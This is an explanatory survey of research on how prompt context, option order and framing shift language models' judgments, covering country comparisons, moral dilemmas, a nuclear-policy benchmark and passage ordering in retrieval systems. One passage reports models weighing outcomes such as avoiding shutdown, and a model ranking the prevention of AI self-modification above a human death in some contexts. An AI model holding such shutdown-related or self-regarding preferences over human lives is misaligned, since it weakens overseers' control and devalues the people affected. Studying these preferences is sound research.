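The task a question is part of can also change the answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models compared pairs of countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The models answered each question either on its own (the "neutral context") or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

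The researchers asked every question with the countries in both orders and kept only the decisions that agreed, about 80% of the total. Option order and ordinary noise therefore made about a fifth of the comparisons inconsistent before the researchers looked at context.

Among the remaining decisions, two contexts produced significantly different results in 37% of 300 tests. The rate was the same for Llama-3.3-70B alone. Smaller changes had a significant effect on that model less often. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce.

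All five models ranked Global South countries above their average rank in the vlog context, and Global North countries above theirs in the neutral context. A question asked on its own is therefore not a neutral baseline. The shifts were larger for matters of taste than for facts such as life expectancy.

Trhlik and colleagues then had the models choose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts (average rank correlation 0.96), but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death when the task was a school essay, but in the news, Reddit and neutral contexts it did so for none of them.

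The researchers also calculated exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For a typical pair, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Like the gap between the best and worst positions, this figure is biased upward. The rates in two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

These changes may not all be errors. A model writing a vlog may be choosing what suits the audience, and the experiment can't separate that from a change in the model's own preferences. But a reader who wants to know which country is more democratic should get the same answer in an essay and in a vlog. The narrator's viewpoint in a moral dilemma can also change the verdict.

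### When should a label decide?

A label should affect the conclusion to the extent that it is evidence about which document is right. Gemma's preference for the update is 1.05 nats in log-odds, which would be justified if updates were right 74% of the time when they disagreed with official guidelines and nothing else distinguished the two documents.

Whether a newer source should be preferred depends on the question. A dated update should normally take precedence when the fact can change and the later writer was in a position to know it, as with an office's closing time. One question in Wan and colleagues' data asks whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction. Some pages describe a collapse in numbers and others a later recovery, so their dates help resolve the conflict.

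A new date on a page is much weaker evidence when the information on the page hasn't changed. Fang and colleagues point out that many websites reset a page's date after correcting a typo or adjusting the layout. A ranking that favors recent dates can promote such a page even though it contains nothing new. A retrieval system would do better to record when the relevant statement last changed and show the model that date.

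An official tone deserves almost no weight, because anyone can write that way. The older models' insensitivity to tone was therefore reasonable, though a reference that supports a claim should count for something. A verified official source should usually settle a question that the institution itself decides, such as a tax rate. But Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted an individual, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, more than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*, on atomic submarines.

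Some source labels change models' judgments even though they should carry no weight. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China.

The same test applies to order. Gemma's preference for the first document, 0.27 nats, would be justified if the first document were right 57% of the time. That could be true in a system that sorted its passages by reliability, but most systems sort by similarity to the question. In Fitch's experiment, each answer came first exactly half the time.

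## Do moral and political judgments change with order and presentation?

Moral and political judgments change with order and presentation, though much more in some models than in others. These changes are harder to interpret than changes in factual answers. When a model reverses its answer about exercise and cholesterol, medical evidence shows which answer is wrong. If one version of a prompt leads a model to blame a man for questioning his girlfriend's choice of tea and another leads it to clear him, the experimenter can see that the model is inconsistent but has no answer key to show which verdict is wrong.

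### Philosophers change their verdicts too

People's moral judgments can also change with the order in which they read scenarios. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some pairs came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a person into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read the footbridge case first, and order affected their judgment of the switch more than that of the push.

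The effect was about as large in philosophers as in the other groups. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means of saving others differently from killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to shrink the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue.

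These experiments compared groups of people who had read the cases in different orders, so they don't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. Flip rates for models therefore have no direct human counterpart. Most studies of models also don't repeat the philosophers' task. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), for example, judged each dilemma in isolation. It notes that people tend to see a bad deed as milder after a worse one, but leaves open whether a sequence of dilemmas would shift a model's answers.

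### The same dilemma told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how models' verdicts change when the same conflict is presented differently. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave 129,156 judgments, blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asking for more information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a verdict as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original text.

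The researchers also changed the prompt around the dilemma. The table separates changes in order from changes in wording. Its first three rows cover the whole collection, and the last three cover 100 unedited dilemmas.

| Change | What it alters | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | One unimportant sentence or detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | Wording, and sometimes evidence | 10.8% |
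| Point-of-view rewrites | Framing | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | Order of the model's output | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | Position of the instructions, and some wording | 22.5% |
| No instructions | The task itself | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva place the effect of surface edits within the noise floor, which ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. That floor is too high for this comparison, because it counts a dilemma as unstable if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of three. If the runs on an unstable dilemma produce only two different verdicts, a new run will differ from the majority one third to two thirds as often as the three runs differ from each other. This lowers the average floor from 8.3% to roughly 3–5.5%, so surface edits probably do have a small effect.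 GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of them, nearly twice its floor even without this correction.

The point-of-view rewrites flipped clearly more verdicts than noise would, but the narrator's viewpoint may not be the main reason. One of the two rewrites kept the original first person but removed references to the forum and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%, only 6 points more. The instructions and verdict names also changed to match each version. Models may apply the forum's customs when they recognize the forum, and judge differently when they don't.

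Each persuasion cue added a sentence to the dilemma or replaced one. In the dilemma about the tea, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across the collection, such self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points.

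In the second case, a model may reasonably change its verdict, because other people's opinions are evidence, though weak. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding moral considerations to a scenario typically made models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose breaking a rule. That change may also be reasonable, because the added considerations are relevant to the choice.

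Of the verdict flips caused by rewriting the dilemmas, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Verdicts flipped most often when they had originally blamed everyone or no one, and least often when they had blamed the other party. Verdicts that varied between runs of the original prompt were about twice as likely to flip after an edit as those that hardly varied.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

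None of these tests rearranged the events of a story. The closest to a pure test of order was asking for an explanation before the verdict. This changed 13% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 30% of Qwen2.5's, and every model's rate of change exceeded its noise floor. The changes went in many directions, so the totals moved less, with the share of verdicts blaming exactly one side falling from 71.0% to 67.2%.

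The effect of moving the instructions is harder to isolate. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the task to the system message, the part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions, they also shortened the definitions of the verdicts. With both changes, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude only 11%.

The paper's best-known figure is that all three protocols agreed in only 35.7% of cases. This figure appears to include the prompt with no instructions, for which a second model inferred a verdict from free-form advice. In a small sample, that model matched two human raters 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters matched each other 68% of the time, so some of the disagreement between protocols may come from misclassified verdicts. On the unedited dilemmas, the three prompts that gave instructions all agreed in 64.8% of cases.

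The paper also concludes that the choice of protocol matters more than anything else it tested. The comparison is uneven, because the protocol tests used a larger share of unstable cases than the rewriting tests did. The protocol sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, which is the most stable kind.

Putting reasons first had a more consistent effect in trolley problems. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They asked models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then give reasons. For scenarios where the groups differed in size, each model's score could range from 0 (it always saved the smaller group) to 1 (it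 always saved the larger).

The average score was 0.792 when models gave their reasons first and 0.641 when they gave their decision first. A model writes from left to right, so a decision it writes first can't draw on reasons it hasn't written yet. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely more on learned associations with the people described, such as a doctor or a criminal.

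Models also gave different kinds of reasons depending on whether they explained themselves before or after deciding. When they decided first, about 62% of their reasons concerned outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and the rest appealed to rules or duties. When they gave reasons first, about 53% concerned outcomes. Models that decided first cited outcomes more often, even though they saved the larger group less often. Reasons given before deciding also matched each model's choice more closely, so an explanation given after a moral verdict is weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

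### Which of two wrongs is worse?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reversed the order of the options in a study of whether a model's moral choices fit any ranking. If a model judges act A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Choices that violate this property, called transitivity, don't fit a single ranking.

The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that violate seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. At each level, a model compared every pair of wrongs, making 21 choices, and then compared them again with the order of each pair reversed. They tested five models with reasoning turned off and read the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers.

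This produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking, but only 8 still did when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the pairs gave a different ranking, or different violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This test is demanding because one changed choice out of 21 can be enough to fail it.

Wasson and colleagues don't report how often single choices reversed, but their published rankings allow a partial count. In 14 of the 30 comparisons, the model produced a complete ranking in both orders. Each complete ranking implies all 21 choices, so comparing the two rankings shows which choices changed.

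| Model | Comparisons with a ranking in both orders (of 6) | Choices that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 of 105 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 9 of 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 of 42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 38 of 42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 of 21 |

GPT-5.2's rankings barely changed with order, while those of the last three models almost reversed. In one set, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst act, and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team as the least bad. When the pairs were reversed, it judged the bake sale worse than killing the squirrel. People had seen a clear difference between the two acts, rating the bake sale 1.9 and killing the squirrel 3.2 on a five-point scale of wrongness.

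The rankings don't explain the near-complete reversals. A strong preference for one position could produce them, but so could a mistake in matching the reversed answers to the descriptions. The count also excludes 16 comparisons in which at least one order produced no complete ranking.

Averaging over both orders and all levels of severity hides the effect of order. In the averages, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini was one of the four, although it had ranked physical harm last in two of its reversed sets.

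### Policy options and political questions

On political questions, models from before 2025 often favoured answers in certain places in the list of options. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models gave fairly similar answers to rewordings and translations of the same question, though they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia. But most of the smaller models in the study favoured certain places in the list.

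In a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, what a state should do in 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by experts. They ran every prompt five times and shuffled the options each time. In the crisis scenarios, which had five options, the models chose each position between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect.

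The imbalance was larger in arms control, where the choice was whether to cooperate with an agreement. Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65.3% of the time. Because the order was random, moving an option from first to second place must have raised Llama's chance of choosing it by about 31 percentage points on average (65.3 minus 34.7). Jensen and colleagues say that position is not a major concern in practice. That is reasonable for their totals over shuffled option orders, but not for a single answer from Llama to such a question.

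All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Each run listed the options in a new order, so this figure combines order effects with noise, although the paper describes it as inconsistency between identical runs. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the adviser served North Korea, compared with 10% when it served the United States. States have different nuclear doctrines, so some of this difference may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of such recommendations by at most 8.3 percentage points in any model.

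In a well-known American survey experiment from 1948, people were more willing to admit Communist reporters to the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters in the Soviet Union. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether answering one political question changes a model's answer to the next. Temkit's results with code, comments and meals suggest that it could, since earlier verdicts in a conversation shifted later ones. Triedman and Shmatikov found that the balance of arguments in the context also shifts models' verdicts on public issues.

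### Verdicts that form as a story unfolds

People who ask a chatbot for advice often tell their story in parts, and the model responds before it has all the facts. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) divided 100 posts from the same Reddit forum into segments and measured the probability of a verdict against the poster as the story progressed. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They rotated the answer options and averaged the results to cancel any preference for an option's position.

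In one condition, the model read the segments with only neutral acknowledgments in between. In the other, a second model played the poster and the tested model replied as an adviser. The models were less inclined to blame the poster in the conversation than when they only read the segments. The difference was greatest early on, when the story was mostly background. As evidence about the poster's conduct arrived, the larger models corrected much of this bias, while the smaller ones tended to keep it.

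Measured against the forum's verdicts, the conversation had made models less accurate by the end of the story when the poster was at fault, and more accurate when the poster was not. For most models, these effects largely cancelled out. Whether the poster was neutral, apologetic or defensive made little difference to the models' final verdicts, but it did change their replies. In one case, the smallest Llama model reassured an apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, and that reply became part of the context for its later judgments.

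A model's own early replies may therefore influence its later verdicts, but the simulated poster also reworded the story, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't vary the order of events within a story, so it can't show whether a model would reach a different verdict if the poster's worst act came first instead of last.

### Does reasoning make moral verdicts steadier?

Longer reasoning does not reliably make moral verdicts steadier, even though it reduces position bias on many factual tasks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their protocol sample to four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B). The models flipped 19.4% of verdicts overall, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The four earlier models flipped 22% to 28% between pairs of prompts with instructions. The small improvement is hard to attribute to reasoning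 because the paper gives no separate noise floor for the reasoning models, and most of them differ from the earlier models in other ways too.

The models' verdicts agreed across prompts in 37.9% of cases where they checked or reconsidered their conclusions under all three prompts, compared with 76.2% where they did neither under any prompt. When one model checked itself on a dilemma, the others usually did too, which suggests that difficult dilemmas cause both the checking and the disagreement. The difference therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable.

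*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison because it tests the same model with reasoning off and on, or at minimal and low settings. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts from the two modes. A "paraphrase pair" is two wordings of the same scenario.

| Model | Verdicts changed by thinking | Paraphrase pairs with the same verdict, instant mode | Paraphrase pairs with the same verdict, thinking mode |
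|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first column shows how often thinking changed a verdict, not whether the new verdict was more stable. Some changes may be noise, since repeated runs in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The paraphrase test does measure stability, and it shows no gain from thinking, although ten pairs are too few to detect a small one. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

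Other results show some signs of improvement with thinking. When Madur varied details such as the nationality or age of the people in ten scenarios, DeepSeek's verdict depended on those details in three scenarios without thinking and in one with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed, so agreement would likely rise somewhat on a rerun even without thinking. The study did not reorder any options or facts, so it does not show whether thinking protects these newer models against order effects in moral judgment.

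## How much does order matter in a working retrieval system, and what can its builder do?

Rearranging the passages that a real search returns usually changes a system's average accuracy by only a few percentage points. In one test, replacing the search method changed it by 17 points. But individual answers vary more than the average does, so a builder who wants consistent answers to the same question has to do more than pick a good order.

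### Why the tests seem to disagree

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested how a passage's position affects a model's answers, first in a controlled arrangement and then with real search results. They searched 27 million Wikipedia passages for answers to questions from three public collections. Four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered from the retrieved passages.

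In a controlled test, one relevant passage was moved through a list of five in which the other four were unlikely to mislead the model. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model most sensitive to position, scored 82.7% with the relevant passage last and 79.0% with it second.

They also measured how misleading an irrelevant passage was. They gave the model that passage alone and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

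1 − P(the model declines).

A passage with a value above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor. Adding one in third place cut Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points on average, and adding one in last place cut it by about 7. Last place, where the distractor did more harm, was also the best place for a relevant passage.

Real searches return both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top. With the strongest search method, the top ten passages included at least one hard distractor for 65.5% of questions. A rule that moves the highest-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore moves some of these distractors there too.

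The table shows accuracy on 1,500 questions with the top five passages. "Favoured places" puts the highest-ranked passages where a relevant passage had done best in the laboratory test. "Least harm" puts them where a hard distractor had done the least damage.

| Model | Ranked order | Reversed | Shuffled | Favoured places | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
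| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No rule differed significantly from shuffling. With ten passages, one rule did in one of the many comparisons.

Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, found larger effects. They moved the gold document through every position in lists of five and ten. The other passages were random ones, related ones without the answer, or ordinary search results, some of which also contained the answer. With random passages, the three larger models showed no significant position bias. In lists of five with related passages, moving the gold document from first to last place lowered Llama 2's score by 12.5% and raised Mixtral's by 6.8%. The bias was generally smaller with ten documents than with five.

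Hutter and colleagues knew which passage held the answer, so they could measure which position a model favours and how strongly. Their design can't measure what a builder would gain from an ordering rule, because the builder of a working system doesn't know in advance which passage is right. Cuconasu and colleagues measured that gain directly in their realistic test, but only as an average over the questions they chose.

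Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered about 72% of questions from the three collections without any passages, and 74.3% with five. The passages hardly raised its accuracy because it already knew most of the answers, so their order could make little difference. Position may matter more when a model answers from a company's private files, since it wouldn't already know what they contain. Both studies also used open models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may be less sensitive to order.

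Two papers suggest different answers about how much passage order matters. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant passages for a question, with no irrelevant passages present, and found substantial differences in performance. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each passage contributed to the answer. The first passages contributed most in ranked lists, but the contributions evened out when the passages were shuffled, so the models tested probably followed content more than position.

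*Stable-RAG* examined individual answers instead of averages. It gave Llama-3-8B five passages, always with the gold document first. Reordering the other four led to a wrong answer in 50.8% of cases, by a measure the paper defines only loosely.

### What the search misses

An answer's position in its passage can affect the result before the language model reads anything, because the opening of a passage tends to influence its embedding most. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grouped questions by where the answer appeared in its passage. When the answer came late, the scores of embedding models and ColBERT-style models, which store a separate embedding for each token, fell by 15.6% on average.

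An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), gives results for each search method. The score in the table, NDCG@10, is 100 when the right passage always ranks first and falls as that passage moves down the top ten. The first two columns use Wikipedia passages averaging 117 words, and the last two use web pages of 500 to 1,024 words.

| Search method | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters | Answer in first third of page | Answer in last third of page |
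|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 76.6 | 79.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 85.2 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| voyage-3-large | 89.9 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| NV-embed-v2 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| BGE reranker v2-m3 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Keyword search is steady because a matching word counts the same wherever it appears. The three rerankers in the study were also steady. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. Embedding models varied a lot. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large lost 14 points on the short passages, while NV-embed-v2 lost about 2 on those and none on the long pages. The ColBERT and reranker results come from smaller samples of questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

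Much of this bias comes from training data. *PosIR* (2026) notes that most answers in MS MARCO, a widely used training set for search models, appear early in the passage. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (2026), Yu, Han and Park trained eight models on questions whose answers were at the beginning, middle or end of a document, and each model came to favour whichever position it was trained on. Training on an even mixture of positions reduced this sensitivity by 56% to 87% on tests designed to measure it. For ModernBERT-base, the gap between the best and worst positions was 43% of the best score after training on early answers, but 9% after training on the even mixture, which also raised its average score.

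Order also matters within a single long document. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and embedded it. The embedding resembled the first article more than the others. In documents that mixed languages, English articles lost less influence than German ones when they were placed later. A newspaper page can combine unrelated articles in the same way, so a reader searching for the third article may never find the page. Spreading the embedding model's attention more evenly over the document reduced the bias without retraining, but required processing each document twice.

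A builder can avoid much of the problem by embedding each article or section separately. Running a keyword search alongside the embedding search also helps, because it can find facts late in a text that the embeddings miss. A reranker improves the order of the candidates it receives but can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

### Fewer passages, better ranked

Better search improved accuracy far more than any reordering of the results. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages in ranked order and measured 51.2% accuracy with keyword search and 68.0% with embedding search. Adding a reranker raised accuracy to 59.3% with keyword search and 68.5% with embedding search. The better methods also returned more hard distractors, but the additional relevant passages helped more than the distractors hurt.

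A reranker helps only if it adds information about relevance that the search lacked. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the reranker relied on embedding similarity, much as the search did, and had little measurable effect. A useful reranker needs a moderate amount of computation. It is usually a small model, but it has to process every candidate passage, which meant 25 per question for Cuconasu and colleagues.

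Once the ranking is good, a longer list adds little for simple questions. With passages in ranked order, going from 5 to 10 changed the four models' accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.7 points. Hutter and colleagues also found no significant improvement from using 10 or 15 documents instead of 5.

Banerjee and colleagues tested search on news questions that each depend on two to four facts from different articles, using 609 articles split into 6,296 chunks. Search found at least one of the necessary chunks far more reliably than it found all of them. When the list of retrieved chunks was a realistic length, missing evidence limited the results more than how well the models read, and the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For questions that need several facts, a builder should keep a longer list or let the system search again for whatever is still missing.

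### Which end should the best passage go to?

A popular response to the U-shaped curve is to put the strongest passages at both ends of the list and the weakest in the middle. The first-ranked passage goes at the front, the second at the back, the third right after the first, and so on inwards, so five passages end up in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Reordering takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it helps.

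Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared it with other orders in *Attention Basin*, using ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each question required facts from more than one of the five retrieved passages. The table gives average accuracy on two question sets.

| Order of the five passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6% | 32.8% |
| Best first | 42.6% | 32.9% |
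| Best last | 43.6% | 34.5% |
| Best at both ends | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| Matched to the model's attention | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Putting the best passages at both ends worked about as well as a random order on one set and slightly worse on the other. Reversing the ranking, so that the best passage came last, worked better on both sets.

Yi and colleagues put the question after the passages in their prompts, so the last passage was nearest to it. Cuconasu and colleagues also put the question last. In their results for the four models with five and ten passages, the reversed order beat the ranked order in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. They tested each order only against shuffling, so they don't comment on this difference. The eight comparisons share questions and models, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be.

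*Stable-RAG* put the question before the passages. All seven modified versions of Llama-3-8B were less accurate with the passages in random order than in ranked order, on all three question sets, by about 2 points on average. Most of those versions had received further training, which may have adapted them to ranked lists.

Together, these results suggest putting the best passage next to the question. None of the studies moved the question while keeping everything else the same, so this is a guess, but it is easy to test. It also fits the finding that when documents conflicted and the question came first, models tended to favor the first source.

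### Ordering by the model's attention

The last row of the table comes from AttnRank, a method that measures how a particular model's attention is distributed across the list. The builder runs about 400 sample prompts, records how much attention the question's tokens give to each place in the model's first layer, and averages the results into a profile of the model. From then on, the system puts the highest-ranked passage in the place with the most attention, the second-ranked in the place with the next most, and so on.

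The profile takes little work to measure and almost none to apply to a new question. But on the two question sets, Yi and colleagues gained only 1.2 and 0.2 points over putting the best passage last. They describe the method as suitable for any model, yet the builder needs access to attention weights, which providers of closed models don't normally supply. The profile also depends on the format of the prompt. When the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", the usual pattern of high attention at both ends disappeared. A builder would therefore have to measure the profile again after changing the template.

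Attention sorting uses the content of the passages as well as their positions. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, noticed that a model gave more attention to a relevant document than to an irrelevant one in the same position, even when it failed to use the relevant one. They had the model produce a single token, added up the attention it had given each document, and moved the documents with the most attention to the end. After repeating this up to five times, they let the model answer.

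One round of sorting is often not enough, because a relevant document far from the end starts at a disadvantage and moves only part of the way there. With 30,000 tokens of invented biographies (about 180 documents), repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two small models. The model must process the whole context again in each round, so sorting five times and then answering means processing it six times.

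*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* tested whether one round of sorting could give the same benefit. For each prompt, it estimated how much attention each position receives regardless of content, corrected for that, and sorted once. The table gives accuracy on 600 questions from the same kind of test.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
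|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, for which one plain sort was already nearly as good as five. It helped the second model, but closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Even that figure may be too high, because an automated research system ran the study and chose its settings using the same questions on which it measured the results.

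Both models are old, and the irrelevant documents in both studies described other invented people, which made the right document easy to distinguish. In a real search, a hard distractor might also receive a lot of attention, and sorting would then move it closer to the question. Some frontier models now find a single planted fact at any depth in the context, so attention sorting can do little to improve their results on that kind of task.

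### Duplicates, opposing sides and labels

A builder can also remove near-copies from the list, since repeated evidence has swayed some models more than an equally long list of distinct evidence. The system can compare the wording or embeddings of the retrieved passages and keep one from each group of close matches. It can also join chunks from the same page under one heading so that they look like one source. These steps take little computation and free space for other material. The evidence for them is indirect, however, because the experiments varied the repetition and did not test a filter. A filter can also delete an independent report that happens to use similar words.

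On a contested question, the wording of the search can determine which side most of the retrieved passages support. A search for "benefits of a wealth tax" will probably return more passages in favor of the tax than against it. The system can run a second search for the opposing view and take passages from both searches.

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how to keep position from favouring one side. For each place in the list, it picks a document from the first group with probability m and from the second with probability 1 − m. If documents from the first group count as +1 and those from the second as −1, the expected slant at that place is

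m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1.

With m = 0.5 everywhere, the expected slant is zero in every position, so neither side gets the better positions on average. The paper also weights each position by how strongly a slanted document there affects the output and adds a term for the model's own slant, so a balanced list can still produce a one-sided answer.

A list split evenly between two sides suits disputes about values better than questions of fact. If nearly all the good evidence on a medical question points one way, an even split misrepresents that evidence.

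Labels give the model information that splitting a document removes. Banerjee and colleagues tested questions about scientific papers that identified the paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. A single paragraph often contains neither, so the search could not reliably match it to its paper. They describe this as a limit of ordinary retrieval that does not affect a model reading whole documents. One of their set-ups put the title, abstract and section markers back around each retrieved paragraph. Cuconasu and colleagues also added the article title and section name to every passage.

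Labeling passages with their title, publisher and date adds perhaps a few dozen tokens to each. The labels let a model choose a newer figure because it is newer, rather than because it came last. They need to be accurate, since models respond to dates and source names even when these don't indicate quality.

### Scoring passages in separate calls

Some systems use a large language model as the reranker and give it the whole list of candidates at once, so its ranking depends on the order of that list. When *ResRank* (2026) reversed its reranker's input list, performance on a standard set of search tests fell by more than 6 points, and a random order scored in between. The paper argues that the problem is mild in practice because the first search already supplies a roughly sensible order. That is true on average, but the reranker is still weakest when the first search has put the right passage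 near the bottom, which is when a builder needs it most. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that its training method reduces the bias but introduces trade-offs.

Scoring each passage in its own call removes the effect of passage order, because the model has no other passages to compare it with. The same holds for grading essays or checking contracts. Scoring 25 candidates this way takes 25 calls, and the system processes the instructions 25 times, although the calls can run at the same time. Separate scores also tie more often than direct comparisons.

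Separate calls work less well when the answer has to combine several passages. A system can ask the model for a short note on each passage and then write the answer from the notes, but the notes still have to be put in some order.

### Why shuffling once is not enough

Shuffling the passages for every question prevents the system from consistently favouring any rank or source. Suppose two passages contradict each other and the model always follows whichever comes first. It will follow the same passage every time if they stay in ranked order, but each one half the time if they are shuffled randomly. However, the person who asks the question still gets only one answer, which is determined by chance.

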